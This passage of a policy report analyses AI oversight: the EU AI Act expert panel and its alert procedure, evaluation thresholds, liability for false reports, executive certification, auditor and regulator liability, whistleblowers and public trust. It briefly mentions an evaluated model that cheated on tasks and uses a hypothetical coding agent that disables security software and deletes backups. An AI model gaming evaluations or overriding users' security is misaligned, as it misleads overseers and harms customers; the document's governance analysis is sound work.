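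A regulator also has an incentive to be too cautious, because the public may blame it for approving a model that later causes harm but will rarely notice the benefits of a model it delayed. Political pressure can have the opposite effect, especially when the developers are large foreign companies. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the Trump administration might treat enforcement as an attack on American business.

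### An expert body advises the regulator

The EU is using the scientific panel to address its shortage of specialists. The panel's 60 members took up their posts on 1 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew. Uuk identifies Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

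The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can issue one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. An alert can lead to a demand for information, an Article 92 evaluation or restrictions on the model.

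The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure. With all 60 seats filled, it works like this:

1. If the panel needs information from a developer, the member leading the task, called the rapporteur, gets the support of at least 20 members and asks the AI Office to request it.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, and must give reasons if it refuses.
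3. If the information arrives, the AI Office may show it to the rapporteur and the members assigned to help, normally two.
4. At least 31 members vote for an alert.
5. The AI Office has another two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. Either two-week period starts again if the AI Office asks for more details.

The third and fourth steps work poorly together. As few as three members may have seen the developer's documents, but 31 have to agree there is a problem. Most would have to trust their colleagues' description of evidence they can't check. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it could make members reluctant to vote for an alert against a company that disputes the facts.

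The AI Office also makes the final decision. The regulation requires it to give reasons for refusing an information request but not for closing an alert, so it could set aside the panel's judgement without explaining why.

Pay may influence what the panel works on. Members receive a fee for leading or helping with a task the AI Office requests. They can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the rules provide no fee for that. Busy scientists may therefore find it easier to answer the AI Office's questions than to investigate something it hasn't noticed.

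The panel's membership has also caused argument. At least four-fifths of the members must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and each of those countries should have at least one member if a suitable candidate applies. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) warned that these quotas could leave the panel with less knowledge of the most advanced models.

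The quotas don't seem to have kept such people out. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, among the members. It doesn't show how many of the 60 have similar experience, or how much time they can spare.

The regulation bars members from having a job or contract with a developer that could affect their independence. It doesn't say whether a contract held by a member's organisation counts, and Apollo signed its agreement with OpenAI in November. Members must publicly declare interests that others could reasonably see as a problem. The Commission must also consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it could keep a member off an inquiry into a particular company.

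Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, before the Commission gained its full powers. But the panel had no members for the first ten months of that year.

The AI Act's scientific panel has since had some influence. Its members contributed questions to the November requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. At their meeting on 23 November, members were still defining the panel's initial work. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

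Britain's AI Security Institute employs full-time government specialists who run their own tests, and by 2025 it had more than 100 people in technical roles. That gives it more capacity to interpret raw evidence than a panel of part-time advisers. But the institute has no power to order changes to a model. If it concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, it would have to persuade the developer or ask ministers to intervene.

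### Setting the threshold before the results arrive

People who agree on what a result means may still disagree about whether it is bad enough to act on. A threshold settles this in advance by linking a particular result to a particular response, such as running extra tests, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

When developers interpret the evidence, they usually set the thresholds too. For example, METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" ability to improve AI. OpenAI knows its models well enough to write a useful definition, but it can change the definition when a new model comes close to meeting it.

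When regulators interpret the evidence, lawmakers or the regulators themselves set the thresholds. For example, the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. But the Act sets no numerical threshold for restricting a model, so officials have to judge each case.

An expert body can recommend a threshold, but an authority that answers to the public should normally decide how much risk people must accept. Scientists can estimate how often a chatbot helps with a cyberattack, but they have no special authority to decide how many such cases are acceptable given its benefits. The EU follows this division only in part, because the AI Office decides how to respond to a risk but the expert panel judges whether the risk justifies an alert.

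*Certified Safe* would split the job between the regulator and the developer, as in aircraft certification. While the model is training, the regulator would list the requirements for releasing it, and the developer would plan experiments to show that it meets each one. They would agree on both before anyone knew the results.

The order matters because people agree more easily on a fair rule before they know whom it will favour. Once METR's three estimates existed, anyone who wanted GPT-5.6 Sol on the market had a reason to prefer 11.3 hours, and anyone who wanted it restricted had a reason to prefer 270. Suppose a rule had already counted cheating as failure, required extra safeguards for a time horizon above 24 hours, and required more tests if the interval crossed 24 hours. METR's standard result, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, would have led to more tests. The parties could still have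 argued about whether METR had identified the cheating correctly, but not about which estimate to use.

A threshold for the chatbot could work the same way. The regulator might require a review whenever estimated misuse exceeds 1,500 cases a month or the filter catches less than 70% of it. The stricter filter would then trigger a review, even though the number of flags had fallen by 90%.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that standard risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and later compares the results with them. They stress that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, which makes good criteria hard to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that experts still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them.

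A badly chosen threshold can quickly become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers can also aim to stay just below a known threshold.

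Schuett and colleagues suggest starting mainly with broad principles and adding more specific rules as knowledge improves. Until then, a regulator could use provisional thresholds and review them every six months. Any change would apply only to later tests. If a developer wanted to change how it counted cheating or misuse, it could report results under both the old and new methods for a while.

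## Who is liable when the information is wrong or a warning is missed?

A regulator can apply a threshold properly only if the figures it receives are accurate, so someone has to be responsible for their accuracy. Accuracy liability is legal responsibility for giving false, incomplete or misleading information, even if no one is harmed. Harm liability is legal responsibility for damage that a model causes.

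Suppose the developer of the coding agent tells the AI Office that the agent turned off security software in 600 sessions last week. The true number is about 1,200, and an engineer had already warned her managers that the detector misses half the cases. The developer could be fined for giving the wrong figure even if no customer lost anything. If the figure had been right but thieves had used one of those sessions to break into a dental clinic's computers, the developer would not be fined for its answer but might owe the clinic compensation.

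### The price of a false answer in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets out the fines for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules for such models;
- ignores a request for information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refuses access to a model for an evaluation;
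- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested, such as a recall.

Because negligence is enough, the Commission doesn't have to prove that the developer lied. In the example, the engineer's warning would make it hard for the company to call the figure an honest mistake. A developer that had tested its detector properly and still got the number wrong would have a much better defence.

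The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million. Makers of finished AI systems who mislead a national authority face a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, according to Mondaq.

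A company that is thinking of hiding something will consider its chances of being caught as well as the maximum fine of €600 million. If it sees only a 5% chance that anyone will discover the false answer, the expected fine is at most €30 million, or about 13 hours of revenue for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The company could gain more than that by lying if the false answer keeps a profitable model on sale for another month.

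Better checks would raise the expected fine more easily than a higher ceiling would. If audits and access to records raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected fine would be up to €300 million. To get the same result with a 5% chance of discovery, the EU would need a ceiling of €6 billion, or 30% of the company's turnover. The calculation leaves out other costs, such as lost customers or an order to take the model off the market. But it also assumes the maximum fine, and the Commission might impose less because it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

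Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Under Article 7(3) of the Commission's July 2026 regulation, the information in that reply must be "correct, complete and not misleading". This duty covers only that reply. Earlier answers to requests for information fall under Article 101 of the AI Act.

The regulation doesn't set a separate fine for breaking Article 7(3). The Commission could argue that Article 101's wording on misleading information also covers these replies, but a developer could answer that the wording applies only to requests for information. The Commission can also reopen a case if it relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information when closing it. It normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each formal step in its investigation restarts that period,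 up to a usual limit of ten years. A developer that misled the Commission into closing a case in 2027 could therefore still face a fine if a former employee revealed the truth in 2031.

### False statements under American law

California, New York and Illinois all prohibit frontier developers from making certain false statements about catastrophic risk. The clearest rule is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

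New York's RAISE Act has a similar ban, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has its auditors look for materially false statements during the yearly audit.

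| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the ban | Catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers, also compliance with their own frameworks | Catastrophic risk and its management | Catastrophic risk |
| Exception for good faith | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Probably the same, since New York copied much of California's wording | Probably similar, since the law follows the same model |
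| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The same scale as New York for breaches of the Act |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The description of New York's penalties comes from the bill summary on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking site. Before the final amendments, the law firm Alston & Bird noted that the RAISE Act doesn't let private people sue for violations.

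California's exception applies only if the developer made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believes that the company's monitoring catches 95% of dangerous activity, but has never asked to see the test results, may meet only the first condition. The exception still protects honest forecasts, which matters because specialists in this field often turn out to be wrong. Without it, companies might publish only what the law requires.

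California's SB 53 was much tougher before it was amended. According to a California Legislature analysis, the changes included adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with a yearly revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. The law doesn't specify whether a false claim that appears in 20 documents counts as one violation or 20. Its penalties apply only to large developers, although its ban on false claims also covers smaller ones.

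The California ban's narrow scope is probably a bigger limitation than its low penalty. The ban usually wouldn't cover a false figure about how often a coding agent turns off security software, unless the figure misled people about a catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a much wider range of claims. It can pursue a company whose statements or omissions are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. If the developer advertised that its agent "never touches your security settings", the FTC could compare that promise with the company's logs.

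The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It normally has to obtain an order first and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Its power over deception covers what companies tell consumers, so it may not extend to a false figure in a confidential report. A different federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly give federal officials materially false information. That law also covers information a company volunteers, such as test results it gives to CAISI.

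A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI developers for possible unfair or deceptive acts (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October the agency sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, an FTC spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

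Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop* that each subpoena runs to more than 50 pages. The subpoenas ask for documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, which would let the FTC compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC also plans to make senior executives testify. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that, as of 1 October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violations. By December there was still no public sign of a case against either company.

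State consumer laws can also cover claims that the new AI laws leave out. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

### Does telling a regulator pass on the responsibility?

A developer that shares its data with a regulator normally remains fully liable for any harm its model causes. Suppose the weekly count of disabled security programs rises from 600 to 6,000. The developer reports this, the AI Office does nothing, and thieves then break into the dental clinic. The clinic could still sue the developer, which couldn't defend itself just by saying that the AI Office had the same figures. The developer could use its reports to show that it had been open, but the clinic could also use them as evidence that the company knew about the fault and left the agent running.

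Similarly, SB 53 expressly provides that its duties add to those in other laws and don't limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. The AI Act's provisions on information requests also don't give developers immunity from lawsuits in return for their answers.

Whether a regulator's formal approval protects a company from liability depends heavily on what the legislature wrote. In 2008 the US Supreme Court decided that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that the FDA has specifically approved, because Congress had barred conflicting state requirements. A year later, the court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label even though the FDA had approved the label. Under the EU, Californian, New York and Illinois rules, no authority approves frontier models as safe, so developers have little basis today for using approval as a defence.

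California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper (2025). The company can still argue that its system didn't cause the harm or that the harm wasn't foreseeable. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September 2026 that developers should be liable for the harm if agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*.

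In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software that goes on the market after 9 December 2026. People who suffer injury or lose property or data will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The rules protect individuals rather than businesses, so the clinic couldn't use them, but one of its patients might be able to.

### Should executives have to sign for the data?

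A fine on the company may mean little to the executive who approved a false answer. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, addresses this problem by requiring the chief executive and finance chief of a publicly traded company to personally certify every annual and quarterly report. They must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false or misleading statement, and that they have assessed the controls that bring important information to them.

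An executive who certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the violation is wilful.

These rules now apply to Anthropic, which became a listed company in mid-November 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But they concern what investors need to know, so they might cover a false claim in the annual report that the company had no serious incidents, but not a misuse figure it sent to the AI Office.

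No law discussed so far requires executives to personally certify monitoring data. The EU's July regulation requires a qualified electronic signature on digital documents, and people who reply to preliminary findings must prove that they are authorized to act for the company. These rules help the Commission establish who sent a document, but they don't make that person liable for its contents.

An AI version of Sarbanes-Oxley could require the chief executive to certify that the company had recently tested its detectors and had disclosed every known gap in its figures. In the coding agent case, the executive's staff would have a strong reason to ask the engineers whether anyone doubted the number. If the engineer's warning reached the chief executive, he or she would risk personal liability by signing the answer.

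Britain has a similar rule for online platforms. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for its answer to an information request. If the company commits an offence by failing to answer, the manager can also face prosecution for not taking all reasonable steps to prevent it.

Personal liability can be hard to enforce. Richard Scrushy, who ran the American hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley's certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty in a huge accounting fraud, but in 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy, who maintained that he hadn't known about it. A rule that punishes only knowing falsehoods can also give executives a reason not to ask. That is a good argument for copying both Sarbanes-Oxley's criminal penalties and its duty to assess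 the company's controls, because an executive who has to describe how the detector was tested can't easily claim never to have thought about it.

### When an auditor misses the problem

An auditor that overlooks a fault may face a negligence claim. The person suing has to show that the auditor owed them a duty of care, worked less carefully than a competent auditor would have, and caused their loss. The developer that hired the auditor can usually establish the duty from their contract, although the contract may cap the damages.

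People outside a contract often can't sue for negligence, at least when they have lost only money. In 1992 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by investors in the failed computer maker Osborne, who had relied on its audited accounts. The court decided that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client, which protects auditors from claims by everyone who happens to read a report. Other people can still sue over careless misstatements if the auditor specifically meant to influence them.

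Courts can be more generous to plaintiffs who are physically injured. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had endorsed them. She claimed it had not tested the shoes properly. By analogy, an auditor that publicly vouched for a medical chatbot might owe a duty to patients who relied on the auditor's opinion.

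An auditor's liability for missing a problem depends heavily on what it was supposed to do, as a European scandal over breast implants shows. The French company PIP secretly filled its implants with industrial silicone, while the German certification firm TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. TÜV announced its visits beforehand, which gave PIP time to hide the evidence. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification firms had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. In 2021 a Paris appeals court found that TÜV had been negligent.

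AI has few settled auditing standards, so it would be hard to prove that a competent auditor would have noticed the coding agent's weak detector. Even with proof, an evaluator as small as METR could hardly compensate a hospital network for a lost week. If every evaluator had to accept unlimited liability, small nonprofits might leave the work to large firms with better insurance. A law could instead cap damages for ordinary carelessness at an insured amount, with no cap for auditors that knowingly approve false figures.

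Evaluators may also have to answer to the FTC. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the agency's inquiry extends to METR, and Curi adds that the agency plans to send subpoenas to outside AI organisations later. The FTC generally can't sue a genuine nonprofit for deceptive practices, but it can demand documents from one. METR's records may simply help investigators understand the developers, so the inquiry doesn't mean that METR did anything wrong.

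### The safe harbour that California dropped

A safe harbour is a rule that shields a party from liability if it meets stated conditions. Early versions of California's SB 813 offered one to developers whose models had been certified by an approved private body. The law firm Pillsbury described it in April 2025 as an affirmative defence against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. The developer could rely on its certificate unless the harm came from intentional misconduct.

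A weaker version, which CalMatters records in its online history of the bill, created a "rebuttable presumption" that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win by presenting enough evidence that it hadn't.

Supporters of a safe harbour can make a strong case. Audits under SB 813 are voluntary, so developers need an incentive to have one. A legal shield would reward a company for letting outsiders look for faults before customers find them. It would also give developers a clear standard to meet, instead of leaving a jury to decide years later what care they should have taken.

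But protecting certified developers from liability would also make a certificate far more valuable to a careless developer. If a developer could choose its certifier and use the certificate to defeat an injured customer's claim, it would have a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier. The factories in Gujarat had much less to gain from a lenient audit, and their auditors still reported that most of the plants exceeding the pollution limit were within it.

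The signed law dropped the safe harbour. Under the final text in GovBuddy, an audit that follows one of the state's recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury its audit, and the injured person can argue that the auditor asked the wrong questions. Failure to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself create liability. The state must also consider material misrepresentations in an auditor's reports when deciding whether to withdraw the auditor's designation.

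### Why injured people can rarely sue the regulator

Suppose the AI Office receives the warning about the coding agent, puts it in a queue and forgets it. The dental clinic's owner might reasonably blame the officials as well as the developer, but she would probably lose in court.

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, with important exceptions, including one for "discretionary" decisions, those that involve judgement about public policy. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris in 1973, victims' families and the airline argued that US officials had certified the plane carelessly. The officials had checked only samples of the manufacturer's work. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government couldn't be sued over that choice, because deciding how to use limited inspectors was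 a matter of policy.

The protection is weaker when officials ignore a specific instruction. In 1988 the court allowed a claim over a polio vaccine to continue because officials had allegedly licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. An AI law that required a regulator to examine every critical incident report within ten days would therefore leave more room for a claim than one that only allowed it to investigate.

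The EU must in principle compensate people for damage its institutions cause, but an injured person has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that gives rights to individuals, and a direct link between the breach and the damage. The AI Act mostly says that the Commission "may" investigate or restrict a model, which leaves it a lot of discretion. If the AI Office missed the two-week deadline for deciding on a scientific panel alert, the breach would be clearer. The clinic would still have to prove that the deadline was meant to protect people like its owner and that a faster decision would have prevented the break-in.

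National regulators often have similar protection. In 2004 the Court of Justice rejected an argument by German savers who had lost money when their bank failed. EU banking rules required supervision, but the court found that they didn't give depositors a right to compensation when it was poor.

The main argument for protecting regulators from lawsuits is that a regulator afraid of being sued might ban harmless models, or avoid collecting information that could later show what it knew. Taxpayers would also pay the damages, even though the developer caused the harm and probably earned money from the model. But the protection gives officials less reason to follow up on warnings. Legislatures can encourage them to do so in other ways, such as having an inspector general investigate missed warnings or requiring officials to publish their reasons for closing an alert.

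### Does liability stop companies from looking?

The most serious objection to liability is that it can punish a company for finding its own faults. A developer's measurements of a problem may become evidence in a lawsuit, while a company that never looked can at least claim it didn't know. Stein and colleagues warned of a similar effect when companies have to report how much misuse they detect.

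In a hypothetical example, a developer correctly suspects that its coding agent deletes customers' backups. If the developer investigates, it will pay €25 million for repairs and compensation and another €15 million in fines. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover the fault, which would cost the developer €100 million.

A law could waive the fines for companies that report promptly and honestly. It could also require companies to search for faults and fine them €80 million if they don't. Suppose the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing that a company hasn't searched, which is easier to spot than a hidden fault.

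| Rules in force | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | €40 million | €10 million |
| Liability and protection for honest reports | €25 million | €10 million |
| Liability and a duty to monitor | €40 million | €50 million |
| All three | €25 million | €50 million |

With these figures, protection for honest reports isn't enough by itself, because not looking for faults still costs the developer less. A duty to monitor makes looking the cheaper choice, and the protection then adds to the incentive. The result would change if outsiders were more likely to find the fault, or if a repair cost less than losing customers. The objection is therefore strongest for rare faults that outsiders are unlikely to notice.

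A company could respond to a duty to monitor by running a cheap search designed to find nothing, so the regulator would need to test the detector, for instance by planting sessions that the detector should flag. Curi reports that President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC chairman co-chairs, announced in October that AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. A rule like that can help only with incidents that a company knows about, so the duty must cover detection as well as notification.

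Aviation has protected honest reports for decades. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, disclose it within 21 days and fix it promptly. The waiver doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm or that legally required monitoring would have revealed.

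Both schemes reduce government penalties but leave injured people free to sue. AI law could do the same, so that customers don't lose compensation in order to give developers an incentive to be honest. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests, which prevents some embarrassment but doesn't stop a lawsuit or a fine. The EU's assurance that an incident report isn't an admission of wrongdoing is also useful, though it doesn't give developers immunity.

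**Whistleblower channels.** Deliberate ignorance is riskier for a company when its employees can safely report hidden faults. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish staff whose job is to deal with critical safety risks for reporting what they reasonably believe is either a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company.

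Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Directors and officers must see the reports at least quarterly, except any that accuse them personally. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

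SB 53's whistleblower protection leaves out contractors, although they do some testing and monitoring. It might also not cover the engineer in the coding agent example, because disabled security software isn't necessarily a catastrophic risk. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported a violation to the authorities.

The EU's whistleblower rules, which have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protect contractors and former employees as well. They also protect people who go public if, for example, the authorities fail to act on a report.

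SB 53's list of people to whom staff can safely speak doesn't include outside evaluators. OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed in October disagree about what happened, but whichever account is right, the Act wouldn't protect a conversation with METR as it protects one with the attorney general. California could extend the list to evaluators with a formal role in monitoring, with rules to protect trade secrets. An employee who knew about a faulty detector could then tell the person checking it without first deciding whether to report her employer to the state.

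## How does the division of duties affect public trust?

Trust is the belief that a person or organisation will do what it should, while trustworthiness is whether it will. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that societies shouldn't simply try to increase trust, because people need to trust only those who deserve it. By that standard, AI monitoring works well when public confidence rises and falls with the quality of the checks.

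A division of duties can reassure people more than it should. Tom's Guide reports that METR assessed whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but expressly excluded whether the model follows its intended goals. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR was open about these limits, but a customer who hears only that an independent group assessed the model may feel reassured about something METR didn't check. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, also worries that companies will test models as a performance to calm the public. She thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

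Monitoring can also be better than people think. The AI Office may be examining the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic carefully, but the public knows little except that the companies sent them. People who distrust sound monitoring may avoid a useful medical chatbot or ignore a warning from the authority that checked it.

### Whom do people want to oversee AI?

Roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that government should require testing of advanced AI models, according to Jefferson Public Radio, which cites a survey by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The station may have the date wrong, because *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same figure, 77%, in summer 2025. Most respondents to the 2025 survey also didn't trust companies to protect their personal data.

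People can want the government to set rules without trusting it to do the job well. TechEquity's *2025 California AI Compass* (2025) found that most Californians distrust both their state government and the federal one. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) found similar doubt in a national poll. Yet American voters prefer required government review to voluntary review, according to the *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

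The Pew Research Center found in *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) that trust in government varies widely between countries. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked whether regulation would make people more comfortable with AI.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus and colleagues | 1,601 adults in California, June–July 2025 | Government should require AI companies to test their most advanced systems and provide a detailed plan for preventing harm | 77% agreed, 57% of them strongly |
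| Klaus and colleagues | The same people | They trust companies to build and use AI in ways that protect their personal data | 59% disagreed |
| TechEquity | 1,400 Californians, 2025 | Whether they trust each level of government | State: 35% yes, 59% no. Federal: 32% yes, 64% no |
| CBS News | 2,064 US adults, May 2026 | Whether US government policy will make sure people use AI appropriately | Two-thirds said certainly or probably not |
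| AIPI | US voters, June 2026 | Whether review of the most capable models before release should be required or voluntary | Required, by nearly three to one |
| Pew | Adults in 25 countries, early 2025 | Whether they trust their own country to regulate AI effectively | Yes: 89% in India, 44% in the US, 22% in Greece |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes | 3,513 UK residents, late 2024 | Whether laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% said yes |

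These results are compatible, because people can want a second check on a company without having much trust in whoever provides it. Participants in TechEquity's focus groups said they distrusted legislators because the tech industry had too much influence over them, and their support depended on seeing that policymakers were independent of the industry. If that holds more widely, an authority that lets developers choose their own auditors may lose some public confidence even if the audits are good.

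A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted companies and government to share responsibility for managing AI, but doubted that companies would manage it responsibly on their own.

Independent experts may start with more public trust. A 2023 study by the University of Queensland and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Respondents had much more confidence in universities and research institutions to develop and govern AI than in governments or companies. That confidence may not extend to evaluators that depend on developers for access, and few people had heard of organisations like METR in 2023.

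The wording of the questions probably inflates some of the figures. Carnegie's respondents had to agree or disagree with a statement that combined testing with a plan to prevent harm, and people tend to agree with statements that sound sensible. None of the questions mentioned drawbacks, such as a later release or higher taxes. The surveys are good evidence that people want outside checks, but weak evidence about which arrangement they would prefer after hearing the arguments.

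### Do people trust AI more when someone has checked it?

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski and colleagues (2023) asked 302 people how much they would trust AI systems in various imagined situations, with and without a label showing that the system had passed an audit. The label increased trust and willingness to use the AI, especially in high-stakes situations. In separate interviews, people thought a label could do more to ease their worries about privacy than about how well the system worked.

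The study didn't involve frontier models. It compared having a label with having none, so it can't show whether people would trust a government inspector's label more than a private auditor's. Participants also couldn't judge the audit behind the label, so a lenient auditor's label might have raised their trust just as much.

### A game with users, developers and regulators

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, use mathematics to study when the public's trust rewards good regulation. Their method, evolutionary game theory, assumes that people tend to copy others in their group who are doing better. Each round of the game has three players:

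- A user adopts an AI system or stays away. The model treats adopting a system as trusting it.
- A developer builds a safe system, which costs extra, or an unsafe one.
- A regulator pays to enforce the rules, or doesn't bother. It receives funding only if the user adopts the system.

The table shows each player's payoff. The calculations use values from Alalawi and colleagues' simulations, except for the user's loss of 2 from an unsafe system, which is illustrative. Each player gains 4 from a successful round, before deductions. Safety lowers the developer's payoff by 0.5, and enforcement lowers the regulator's by 0.5. Punishing an unsafe developer lowers the developer's payoff by 1.5 and the regulator's by another 0.5.

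| Developer | Regulator | Gains if users adopt regardless (user / developer / regulator) | Gains if users adopt only when the regulator has a good record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 / 3.5 / 3.5 | 4 / 3.5 / 3.5 |
| Safe | Doesn't enforce | 4 / 3.5 / 4 | 0 / −0.5 / 0 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | −2 / 2.5 / 3 | −2 / 2.5 / 3 |
| Unsafe | Doesn't enforce | −2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

If users adopt the system regardless, the regulator always does better by not enforcing the rules. The developer then earns 4 from an unsafe system and only 3.5 from a safe one, so it stops making the system safe. Users lose 2 each time they use it and eventually learn to stop using it. A larger fine wouldn't help, because the regulator wouldn't impose it.

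The result changes if users check the regulator's record first. If the regulator stops enforcing the rules, its payoff falls from 3.5 to zero. While it enforces them, the developer gets 3.5 from a safe system and 2.5 from an unsafe one. When the regulator enforces the rules and the developer builds a safe system, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Their equations imply two conditions for this good outcome to last:

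*x × b<sub>R</sub> > c<sub>R</sub>* and *x × u > c<sub>P</sub>*

Here *x* is the share of users who will adopt AI if the regulator has a good record, *b<sub>R</sub>* is the regulator's funding, *c<sub>R</sub>* is the cost of enforcement, *u* is the punishment for an unsafe developer, and *c<sub>P</sub>* is the cost of safety. With the values above, the first condition requires *x* to be more than an eighth, and the second requires it to be more than a third.

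This version of the model assumes that everyone else avoids AI, but many people would probably use it without checking anyone's record. If they did, the developer's condition would include all users, while the regulator's would include only the careful ones. It could then be enough to keep the regulator working if about one user in eight were careful. Those careful users might be hospitals and banks with staff who read audit reports.

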